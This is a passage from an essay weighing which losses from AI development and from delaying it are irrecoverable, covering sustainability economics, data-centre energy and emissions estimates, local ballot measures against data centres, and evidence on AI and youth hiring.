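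A loss is irrecoverable if it cannot be undone, whatever its size, though people easily confuse irrecoverable losses with catastrophic ones. Losing a wisdom tooth is irrecoverable but hardly matters. The German destruction of most of Warsaw's Old Town in the Second World War was a catastrophe, yet Poles rebuilt the district using old paintings and architects' drawings, though they could not bring back the dead. Sunstein describes irreversibility as a kind of amplifier that makes a serious harm worse but leaves a trivial one trivial.

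Expensive losses are harder to separate from irrecoverable ones, because almost any repair becomes impossible at some price. A sensible test is whether the people responsible for the repair can afford it. A rich state can dredge a poisoned harbour, but a fishing village can't without help. If a government has the money and would rather spend it elsewhere, the loss is only expensive, and calling it irrecoverable gives the government an excuse not to pay for the repair.

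Whether a loss is recoverable is a separate question from whether it has been compensated. A farmer whose uninsured cattle drown in a flood could recover with enough money for a new herd, even if he never receives it. A widow whose husband dies at work has suffered an irrecoverable loss, even if she receives a generous pension. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, on whom Page and Heyward draw, distinguishes compensation that replaces people's means, so that they can carry on as before, from compensation that helps them pursue different ends. Money for a new herd is the first kind. Retraining a farmer whose land has turned to desert is the second, which Page and Heyward rank lower because it leaves him with a different life from the one he chose. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, an article on small island states that may vanish under the sea, argues that both kinds fail people who lose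 a homeland, and that offering them new ends may even add to the harm.

### Whether people can replace what nature provides

The question about substitutes also divides economists who study whole economies. They use "capital" to mean any stock that produces useful things over time. *A Framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) lists four kinds: manufactured capital such as machines and buildings, the human capacity to work, the social networks and organisations that coordinate that work, and natural capital such as forests, minerals and a stable climate.

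Supporters of weak sustainability hold that only the total matters. A country may use up its forests and oil if it builds enough factories and schools in exchange. Dietz and Neumayer (2006), in *Weak and Strong Sustainability in the SEEA*, give the usual measure, known as genuine saving:

genuine saving = national product − consumption − wear on produced capital − loss of natural capital

The rule is that this figure should not stay below zero for long. A country passes if it loses $10 billion of forest in a year but adds $12 billion of factories, after allowing for wear.

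The rule makes sense only if factories can replace forests. The economists who developed it in the 1970s assumed that output is Y = K<sup>a</sup>R<sup>b</sup>, where K is produced capital, R is the flow of natural resources, and a and b are fixed numbers. If a is three times b, an economy that halves its use of resources can keep its output steady with 26 percent more produced capital, and it can repeat this exchange any number of times. But if R reaches zero, output does too. Dietz and Neumayer say weak sustainability requires at least one of three conditions: resources are superabundant, produced capital can replace them at least as easily as this formula implies, or technology makes the remaining resources more productive faster than people use them up.

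Supporters of strong sustainability think that some natural capital has no replacement, so people must preserve it however much they build. Ekins and colleagues call natural capital critical if it performs important environmental functions that manufactured capital cannot. Dietz and Neumayer would also protect what no other part of nature can replace, and they consider whether losing it would be irreversible, very costly or unethical. They think substitutes can often replace raw materials and can replace some waste disposal and scenery, but almost certainly cannot replace the systems that supply breathable air, water, food and a stable climate. Hardly anyone would forbid all use of natural capital, a position the economist Herman Daly called "absurdly strong sustainability".

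Dietz and Neumayer concede that nobody can refute either view, because both depend on claims about the distant future. Ekins and colleagues nevertheless have a good reason for starting from the strong view, which assumes that nature is hard to replace. They can still examine each case and find exceptions. If they instead started by adding everything up in dollars, they would already be assuming that replacement works, and could not learn from the total that it doesn't.

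An accelerationist who expects AI to invent a replacement for whatever development uses up is relying on weak sustainability, specifically on technology advancing faster than the damage. That is reasonable for copper, because a shortage raises the price and gives engineers years to respond, but not for breathable air, because people would die before they could invent a replacement.

### Six hard cases

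The Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, died out in 2000. Three years later scientists cloned the last one from frozen cells, but the kid died within minutes, and even a healthy clone, also female, would have had no mate. Nobody can yet restore the ibex, though that could change. Buhr and colleagues note that, because of attempts to revive extinct species, whether extinction is permanent depends partly, at least in theory, on technology and on whether people want to try. A species that left no usable DNA is gone for good. Another wild goat may graze the same slopes and fill much the same role in the ecosystem without bringing back the lost species.

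A dead language can come back if people have kept enough of it. Hebrew had hardly any native speakers for well over a thousand years, but Jews went on reading, writing and praying in it, and millions now speak it from childhood. Ubykh, a language of the Caucasus, lost its last fluent speaker in 1992, but linguists had recorded him at length, so a determined community could still learn a good deal of it. If nobody wrote down or recorded a language, no amount of money will bring it back, and its speakers' descendants may not accept another language as a substitute.

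Time is the main obstacle to restoring an old forest. Redwoods are cheap to plant, but replacing a thousand-year-old tree takes a thousand years. Buhr and colleagues cite two influential studies of climate tipping points that use a "political" horizon of less than a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A felled redwood forest is irrecoverable on the shorter horizon, but people might restore it on the longer one, provided its other species survive somewhere. In the meantime, a plantation could replace the forest for a sawmill but not for an owl that nests only in old trees.

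A lost decade of schooling may be recoverable for a country but not for the people who missed it. China suspended its university entrance examination in 1966 and did not hold it again until late 1977. About 5.7 million people then took it, and fewer than one in twenty won a place. The country went on to train a great many engineers and doctors, but many of the people who had missed their chance never went to university. Studying at forty can't give someone the career they would have started at twenty.

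Publishing a dangerous design is an unusual kind of loss because only secrecy is lost. In 2005 researchers published the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. No one can make the sequence secret again. But the secrecy mattered because it protected people, and a good vaccine might protect them as well or better. Whether such a loss is irrecoverable therefore depends on whether defenders can develop adequate protection before somebody uses the design. They might manage that for one virus but not for a cheap weapon that has no defence.

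One human death is the clearest of the six cases. Nobody can restore the person, and although an employer may fill their job, their family can't replace them. The loss is complete for the person who died and those who loved them. Society goes on, so a single death is irrecoverable without being a catastrophe on any larger scale.

### When nobody is left to repair anything

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's future potential. Extinction is the extreme case of irrecoverable loss because every repair needs someone to carry it out. Ekins and colleagues observe that the destruction of manufactured goods is very rarely irreversible, and only becomes so if the knowledge of how to make them is also lost. Warsaw could be rebuilt because the drawings survived, and so did people who could read them. After extinction, no one would be left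 to use such drawings, even if they survived for centuries.

Even an enormous disaster usually leaves people able to rebuild. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. The population recovered, over roughly two hundred years, because the survivors had children, knew how to farm and could copy books.

The definition also covers disasters that people survive, such as a permanent tyranny or machines that take control and keep it. These are harder to identify because calling them permanent is a prediction, and many regimes that claimed they would last forever have fallen. Dictators die, soldiers refuse to shoot, and foreign rivals invade. A worldwide government guarded by obedient machines might face none of these dangers. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't prove that such a government would last.

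### Irrecoverable losses on both sides

Delaying AI can also cause irrecoverable losses. Advocates of precaution often say that people can build AI later but can't undo a disaster, which is true of humanity as a whole but not of a patient who dies next year of a disease that faster progress would have cured. Her death can't be undone either, though nobody can say how many such deaths a given delay would cause.

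Sunstein found the same difficulty throughout environmental policy, where every option tends to risk some irreversible loss. A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear power stations, which also carry lasting risks. American appeals courts once presumed that judges should halt projects that broke environmental law, but they made an exception where halting a project would itself do lasting harm. Banning the use of a logging road, for instance, could stop foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through a national forest. Fisher, who had helped develop the argument for keeping options open, concluded that in the abstract this argument does not settle whether to cut emissions early or wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, but money spent on cutting them is also hard to recover.

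Irreversibility alone favours neither caution nor speed. People who invoke it still have to estimate how likely each loss is and how large it would be.

Some advocates of precaution would answer that the two losses differ in kind, because after one person dies, others can mourn, learn and protect the next patient, while extinction leaves nobody to recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known version of this argument in 1984. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the lesser war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the lesser one could rebuild civilisation, which might then last for a very long time.

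How far Parfit's conclusion holds depends on whose interests count. With eight billion people alive, a war that kills everyone rather than 99 percent adds 80 million deaths to nearly eight billion. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist, the extra loss is those deaths and the end of everything the survivors hoped to pass on. On an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might come to exist, the extra loss includes all future generations, and Parfit's conclusion follows easily. A dying patient may find the distinction hollow, since her own capacity to recover is also about to end.

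Even if two losses differ in kind, one doesn't necessarily outweigh any amount of the other. Suppose a government could save a million people for certain by accepting a one-in-a-trillion chance of human extinction. That risk amounts to 0.008 deaths on average among people now alive, and hardly anyone would let the million die to avoid it. As Sunstein remarks about incommensurable goods, something can be irreplaceable and still not be worth every possible sacrifice. Delay might also damage humanity's capacity to recover, for example if governments built a worldwide surveillance system to enforce a ban and nobody could later dismantle it.

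The reply is stronger as a point about correcting mistakes. If too many people die because of a pause, a government can end it and prevent further deaths, though it can't undo the earlier ones. Nobody can reverse a decision that has led to extinction. This is an advantage of a pause, but only if those in charge are able and willing to lift it. Stephen Breyer observed when he was an appeals judge that officials grow attached to what they have begun, and that agencies are much less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just started. A ban with its own treaty, inspectors and budget might be just as hard to abandon. If it lasted the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested, most people alive at the start would die before it ended.

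## Ecological damage and how much of it can be undone

The four-question test for irrecoverable loss is easiest to try on ecological damage, because scientists have measured so much of it. The measurements can still be misleading, because the same amount can seem large or small depending on the comparison. AI now uses roughly as much electricity as Sweden, or about half a percent of the world's total.

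### What AI uses up

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, produces the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7 percent of the total that year and may use about 3 percent in 2030.

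Much of that has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also stream films, store photographs and run payrolls. The IEA expects centres built around AI chips to use about 465 TWh in 2030, a little over three times their 2025 use. That implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, or half a percent of the world's electricity.

AI stands out more in the growth figures. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, demand rose 17 percent at data centres and by half at AI-focused ones that year, while total electricity demand rose 3 percent. But data centres started from a small base, and Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) lists industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main sources of growth in 2025. The strain is mostly local. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half the growth in American electricity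 demand, and they already use 20 to 30 percent of the supply in some regions where operators cluster.

The IEA projects that emissions from data centres will double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO<sub>2</sub>) in 2035. That would be about 2 percent of the world's power-sector emissions that year, and roughly 1 percent of the 38 billion or so tonnes that all energy use now releases annually.

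Figures for other resources are older and rougher. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres account for about 560 billion litres of water a year, mostly at the power stations that supply them rather than in their own cooling systems. That is about 0.01 percent of the fresh water people take from rivers, lakes and wells. The same report put data centres' needs in 2030 at about 2 percent of today's demand for copper and about a tenth of today's supply of gallium, a metal used in power electronics. *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang et al., 2024) estimated a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of discarded hardware between 2020 and 2030. The world throws away more than 60 million tonnes of electronics every year, so AI's share is under 1 percent.

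Data centres take up very little land. The site of Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Louisiana, covers about 9 square kilometres. A thousand sites of that size would cover less than 0.01% of the world's land, though the loss would still matter to people whose farms or marshes were built over.

### One data centre, worked through

The largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimated its IT power, meaning the power for the computers alone, at 946 megawatts. At constant full load for a year, and with gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> per megawatt-hour supplying all of it:

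946 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 million MWh, or 8.3 TWh

8.3 million MWh × 0.4 tonnes ≈ 3.3 million tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>

About 700,000 typical American cars emit as much. It is also less than a hundredth of a percent of the world's CO<sub>2</sub>.

Both assumptions push the estimate up, but leaving out cooling pushes it down. The IEA says the best large centres use 1.1 to 1.2 units of electricity in total for each unit that reaches the computers. At 1.2, Colossus 2 would use 9.9 TWh and emit 4 million tonnes. Running the computers at an average of 70 percent of full load would cut that to 2.8 million tonnes. Emissions would be higher with simple gas turbines, which developers can install quickly but which burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than the efficient plants assumed here. So 3.3 million tonnes is a reasonable middle figure for a centre that runs on gas, but far too high for one that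 runs on nuclear or solar power.

### From a refilled reservoir to a lost species

Cooling water is often the easiest loss to restore. If a data centre draws on a river or reservoir that refills each winter, the water returns within a year after the operator stops using it. The loss can be serious for neighbours during a drought, but they recover when it rains.

Groundwater can be slow to recover where people pump it faster than rain replaces it. The High Plains aquifer, which lies under eight American states, would take about 6,000 years to refill naturally if farmers emptied it. Some aquifers can never refill completely. In California's San Joaquin Valley, farmers pumped so much in the twentieth century that the ground sank by more than eight metres in places, and the collapsed clay layers underneath will never hold as much water again. A rich city can pipe in water from elsewhere, but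 a poor city or a spring-fed wetland may have no substitute for the aquifer.

CO<sub>2</sub> falls between the two. Oceans and plants absorb about half of what people emit within decades, but the IPCC estimates that 15 to 40 percent stays in the air for more than a thousand years. Direct air capture, which uses machines to filter CO<sub>2</sub> from ordinary air, can remove it sooner. It now costs very roughly $500 to $1,000 a tonne, so removing the emissions of a gas-fired Colossus 2 would cost $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion a year. The leading data-centre companies plan to spend about $715 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, so they could afford to do this for a few such centres. In theory, then, those emissions are a recoverable though expensive loss, but the plants needed to remove them don't exist. Stratos, a plant in Texas, is designed to capture 500,000 tonnes a year, and Colossus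 2 alone would need nearly seven like it. Removing the 350 million tonnes that the IEA projects for 2035 would take 700 such plants and cost up to $350 billion a year.

Habitats recover slowly and often incompletely. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos et al., 2012) compared 621 restored or created wetlands with natural ones. Even after a century, their plant and animal life and their carbon storage were still about a quarter below natural levels. A developer who drains a marsh and digs a new one elsewhere therefore replaces most, but not all, of what was lost, and only after many decades.

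Extinction is the only damage here that nobody can undo. A data centre will rarely cause one by itself, because few species live only on a plot that size, but the mines that supply its materials might. Tiehm's buckwheat, a small yellow wildflower, grows only on about ten acres of Nevada, beside a lithium deposit that a company has permission to mine. Most of the lithium would go into electric cars, but data centres are now also buying large batteries to smooth out sudden swings in their power use, so AI adds a little to the pressure to mine there.

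### Tipping points

Ecological damage can grow out of proportion to its cause once it passes a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower and warmer air, which melts it faster. Because the surface would then lie lower, the ice would grow back only if the climate became colder than it was when the melting took hold. Scientists call this hysteresis, the failure of a system to return to its old state after the cause of the change has gone.

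The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, written by about 160 scientists from 23 countries, concluded that the world has reached its first climate tipping point, in warm-water coral reefs. It put the reefs' threshold at about 1.2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C, and the world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. According to the report, the Amazon rainforest, the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, and the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe could all pass their thresholds below 2°C. Peter Mumby, who studies reefs at the University of Queensland, disputes the claim about corals. He agrees that reefs are in decline but thinks some could adapt and survive 2°C of warming.

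The damage depends on how long warming stays above a threshold, as well as how far above it goes. An ice sheet takes centuries to respond, so it might survive a short period of excess warming, whereas corals can bleach and die in a single hot summer. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the International Energy Agency's latest yearly outlook, reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Even on the path that brings warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, it first reaches 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades.

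AI directly contributes very little to global warming. The IPCC's central estimate is that every trillion tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> warms the world by about 0.45°C. If data centres emitted 350 million tonnes a year for 25 years, the total of 8.75 billion tonnes would warm it by about 0.004°C.

The contribution could still do harm, because nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are. Suppose that one lies between 1.5 and 2.5°C, with every point equally likely, and that warming will peak within that range. An extra 0.004°C then has about a 0.4 percent chance of pushing warming past the threshold. For an ice sheet that could raise the seas by seven metres, that is a small chance of an enormous loss. But aviation emits more than twice as much CO<sub>2</sub> as data centres would in 2035, and cement several times as much, so emissions alone are a stronger reason to halt aviation than to halt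 AI.

A stronger environmental case against AI concerns what people will do with it. The energy writer Richard Heinberg, in *If You're Driving Off a Cliff, Do You Need a Faster Car?* (Resilience, 2023), compared AI to money, metal weapons and fossil fuels, each of which sped up everything people were already doing. He thought people were already using up soil, wildlife and a stable climate too fast, and that AI would leave them less time to change direction. On this view, AI's half a percent of the world's electricity matters far less than whether AI speeds up the activities that use the rest.

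### What building more slowly would change

Building data centres more slowly does most good where damage depends on the rate of use. An aquifer holds steady if

water pumped out each year ≤ water that seeps in each year.

If an aquifer gains ten billion litres of water a year and its users take nine, a data centre that takes two more will start to deplete it. Delaying the data centre by a few years could give the city time to build a plant that cleans waste water for cooling, which would prevent the depletion.

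The total amount of CO<sub>2</sub> emitted matters much more than when it is emitted. A tonne emitted in 2037 warms the world almost as much in the long run as a tonne emitted in 2027, so delay only postpones the damage unless the same computing would cause fewer emissions later. There are two reasons to think it would.

Cleaner power takes time to build. The IEA reports waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many places, and two to three years for a transformer. Developers who don't want to wait are burning gas on site, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If 15 gigawatts ran all year at the emission rate used for Colossus 2, they would release 53 million tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>. Gas plants can run for thirty years or more, so a plant built to save a developer three years can add emissions for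 decades. Data-centre operators have also signed conditional deals for 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, but the first are not due until around 2030.

The other reason is that later computers do the same work with less electricity. The IEA reports that leading AI chips do 30 to 40 percent more computation per watt each year, and cites research in which better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If both trends continued for two years, training a model of the same ability would take about 7 percent of the electricity, because the chips would use a little over half as much per calculation and the model would need an eighth as many calculations. Many features of a data centre, such as its cooling system, are also expensive to change once it is built, so a rushed design wastes power for as long as the centre runs.

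Developers who waited two years would probably use the savings to train a bigger model than the one they had postponed. Delay therefore reliably reduces emissions only if something also limits their total.

Accelerationists can reply that clean supply is already keeping up with demand. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* puts growth in renewable generation at about 1,000 TWh a year until 2030, and growth in data centre demand at about 93 TWh a year. The IEA expects renewables, gas and nuclear power to cover all the new demand while the power sector's emissions fall. Technology companies also signed around 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, which helped developers finance new wind and solar farms. This is a good answer to the fear that AI's power use will wreck the climate, but a weaker argument that AI does no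 damage, because a solar farm that supplies a data centre could often have replaced a coal plant instead.

Delay may only postpone the loss of habitats and species. If a company bulldozes the last site of a rare plant, the plant goes extinct whether that happens in 2027 or 2037. But ten years is long enough to survey the ground, collect seeds or choose another site, if anybody uses the time.

### AI as a climate remedy

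The main reply to all of this is that AI will save far more than it uses. The IEA finds that well-documented uses of AI, such as adjusting factory processes and running power grids more efficiently, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3 percent of what the world's consumers and industries use. Data centres are projected to use only 3.4 exajoules of electricity in 2030. The agency's 2025 report also estimated that wide adoption of existing AI tools could cut CO<sub>2</sub> emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. *Green and intelligent* (Stern et al., 2025) estimated larger cuts of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from better power grids, meat substitutes and cleaner cars.

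If either estimate is right, AI would cut emissions by several times the 350 million tonnes that data centres would emit. But both estimates assume wide adoption, and adoption is slow. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle, and only a tenth of the world's electricity use falls under policies that open up the data such tools need. The same tools also help companies find and pump oil and gas.

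Rebound effects reduce the savings further. When a machine becomes more efficient, running it becomes cheaper, so people run it more. If a factory expects to save 100 units of energy but saves only 70 because it produces more, the rebound is 30 percent. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after engineers had made steam engines more efficient.

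Rebound explains at most part of the growth in AI's electricity use. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. If each task took a tenth of the energy, people must have run the equivalent of fifteen times as many. Better models would have attracted more users even if prices had stayed the same, and people have also moved to heavier uses. In the IEA's comparison of language models, a simple text reply from a medium-sized model took 0.05 watt-hours, while an agent that reasoned through several steps took about 50, a thousand times as much.

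Whether AI helps the climate depends on rebound outside the data centre. AI might save 13 exajoules, while data centres use 3.4, so rebound would have to cancel about three quarters of the savings before AI used more energy than it saved. But AI could also make the whole economy grow faster, which the IEA estimates would raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. Since AI might save about 3 percent, nobody can be confident on these figures whether it will raise or lower energy use.

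Accelerationists care more about the claim that AI might invent something, such as a better battery or a way to make fusion power work, though this is harder to quantify. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> a year, so completing the switch to clean energy a year earlier could avoid as much CO<sub>2</sub> as data centres would emit in a century at their 2035 rate. If slowing AI delayed that switch, the delay would also cause irrecoverable ecological losses, such as reefs killed by the extra warming.

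Whether AI can speed up the switch from fossil fuels depends on what is slowing it. Some obstacles are technical, as with steel, cement and long flights. But solar and wind power are already cheaper than fossil fuels in most places, and they are held back mostly by permits, power lines, politics and money. Evans quotes IEA head Fatih Birol as saying that the energy crisis around the Strait of Hormuz is "turbocharging" the shift to electric power. People are making that shift with existing technology because they fear losing their oil supply.

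### The ecological economists' critique

Ecological economists treat the economy as a part of nature that cannot outgrow it. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI. AI researchers worry about aligning AI with human values, and O'Neill and colleagues think the economy that builds it is already misaligned with those values because it aims at endless growth. They note that humanity has crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which scientists think the Earth stays safe for people. They argue that if advanced AI made this economy grow explosively, the damage could be catastrophic, and the scale of new production would outweigh any gain in efficiency. They also point out that more than 80 percent of studies describe AI's effect on the environment as positive, but that most of these look at a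 single application and ignore effects across the whole economy.

Some forecasts have the economy growing by 30 percent a year once AI can replace human labour. Emissions would then rise unless each dollar of output caused at least 23 percent less CO<sub>2</sub> every year. In recent decades, CO<sub>2</sub> per dollar has fallen by about 2 percent a year. Clean energy could in principle bring it to zero, but if energy use also grew by 30 percent a year, waste heat alone would warm the planet after about sixteen years as strongly as all the CO<sub>2</sub> people have added to the air. This would not apply to energy from sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

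O'Neill and colleagues propose fixed limits on energy and materials, which could include "compute budgets" and caps on data centres' energy use, or taxes high enough that only valuable uses of AI are worth running. They want AI companies to stop pursuing profit, and they favour specialised tools over agents that act by themselves. They would also replace growth as a goal with "satisficing", or giving everyone enough while staying within the planet's limits.

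The best available estimate of how AI-driven growth would affect energy demand comes from the IEA's economic model, built with OECD figures. In the model, energy demand rises by only 1 to 4 percent because the growth is concentrated in office work and wealthy economies, where each extra dollar of income requires relatively little energy. The agency also finds that energy policies and technologies affect demand much more than any boost from AI. The record of some rich countries supports this. Britain has roughly halved the emissions from its own territory since 1990 while its economy has grown by about four fifths, although part of the reduction came from importing goods made elsewhere.

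The two sides mostly assume different futures. The IEA's economists add up productivity gains task by task, which suits AI that makes accountants faster. O'Neill and colleagues worry about AI that replaces accountants and then runs research laboratories, and a model that leaves out such AI can't refute that concern. The IEA has the better case if growth stays ordinary, but explosive growth would favor the ecological economists, so accelerationists who promise tenfold growth can't use the IEA's argument.

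Even then, the critique is a weaker argument for slowing AI than it seems. A firm cap on carbon or water works however fast AI improves, because efficiency gains can't raise a total fixed by law. Accelerationists could accept such a cap and still build as fast as it allowed. But governments have failed for thirty years to agree on a binding global limit for carbon, and an economy that doubled every three years would give them much less time to do so.

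### Who pays for the data centres

People who live near data centres have begun to vote on them. On 3 November 2026, Americans decided 41 local ballot measures, and *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 40 results in favour of limits. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers or endorsed their projects. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a public vote on any development that covers over 50 acres, uses over half a million gallons of water daily or draws over 20 megawatts of power, a threshold that Colossus 2 exceeds 47 times over.

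*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters in the ten states worried about energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) says the results also reflect anger about pollution and a campaign that Black environmental organisers have fought for years. In Memphis, for example, residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood, have opposed the gas turbines that xAI installed for the first Colossus data centre.

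Most of these harms can be reversed. A utility can refund a bill, and the IEA finds that data centres need not raise prices if regulators make them pay for the power lines and plants they require. Where a region has spare power, a large new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs. But exhaust from gas turbines contributes to asthma and heart disease, and a death from either is as irreversible as the death of a patient waiting for a cure.

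The votes are better evidence of who bears the local harm than of how large it is. Residents get noise, exhaust and perhaps higher bills, while users and shareholders everywhere share the benefits, so a town can sensibly refuse a data centre that would do the world more good than harm. Refusal may also send the project to a place with less power to object. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the harm from mining, water use and discarded hardware already falls heavily on poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones keep most of the profit. People who live beside a copper mine in Peru or a scrapyard in Ghana had no vote in any of the 41 ballots.

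## Social damage and how much of it can be undone

Social damage can also outlast its cause. European unemployment rose during the oil crises of the 1970s and stayed high in the 1980s, after the crises had passed. In 1986 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers called this hysteresis, a word scientists also use for ice sheets that don't grow back at the temperature that melted them. They argued that people who still had jobs bargained for wages that suited themselves and left employers little reason to hire anyone else. People who are unemployed for years also lose skills and contacts, and employers start to avoid them.

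Speed matters because the harm depends on the gap between how far conditions have changed and how far people and institutions have adapted. In a simple model,

gap next year = gap this year × (1 − a) + v

where v is the change that each year adds and a is the share of the gap that people close in a year. If v stays constant, the gap settles at v ÷ a. Suppose AI takes the jobs of a tenth of all workers, and each year a fifth of those still looking find new work. If the losses are spread over thirty years, about 1.7 percent of workers are looking at any one time. If they all come within three years, the figure peaks at about 8 percent.

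But the average wait for a new job is five years either way, so in this model moving faster concentrates the hardship without increasing the total. Speed does extra damage only if people adapt more slowly when the gap is wide. That seems likely, because retraining courses fill up, skills fade during a long wait, and a government that has lost tax revenue has less to spend on help.

### Entry-level work and training

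New office workers usually earn their pay with simple tasks, such as checking figures or fixing small bugs, while they learn harder ones from colleagues. If AI does the simple tasks more cheaply, a company saves money by hiring fewer beginners, but ten years later it may have no experienced staff to promote.

The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent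 lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and less because more of them left. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mostly helps people work, employment held steady or grew. High interest rates and remote work don't predict that pattern. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is wider in the payroll data than in national surveys. Critics pushed back as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune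 (2026).

French employers have also become slower to hire. In October 2026, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet firms that use AI intensively do not employ significantly fewer people than other firms, and fewer contracts are ending. If workers stay in their jobs, newcomers find fewer openings even when nobody is dismissed, much as Blanchard and Summers described in Europe.

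Canadian evidence suggests AI plays a smaller role. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study, which found that young people may be having more trouble getting jobs but that AI is not necessarily to blame. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The agency's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI.

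Other Canadian figures mostly support this. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found the weakness concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20 percent by mid-2026. Teenagers work mostly in shops and restaurants, where language models can do little of their work. Overall youth unemployment fell from 14.6 percent in September 2025 to 12.6 percent in July 2026 (Business Data Lab, 2026), while AI was improving quickly. But the Bank of Canada has found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI now have more trouble finding work relative to others, although workers in those occupations don't lose or leave their jobs more often.

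These findings can be reconciled. The American study compares young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs, so a slump that affected all of them equally would not produce its 19 percent gap. Canada's slump seems to have causes well beyond AI, but it could mask a smaller effect of AI on some office jobs. Hiring has fallen, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause of part of that fall. Lasting damage to careers has been projected but not observed.

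Earlier downturns suggest that young people can recover. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadian men who graduated in a recession earned about 9 percent less at first and caught up within roughly ten years, partly by moving to better employers once those employers were hiring again. If AI continues to do the simple tasks, hiring may never return to normal by itself, and somebody would have to pay companies to train beginners. The American government already pays hospitals to train young doctors, so a rich country could afford to do this more widely. As with China's lost decade of university entrance, such payments would help the country more than the people who had already missed their start.

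### Expertise

A profession can also lose beginners who choose to leave. In autumn 2026, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected anonymous answers from 268 mathematics graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 universities. According to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, they had planned only a small questionnaire for their own department.

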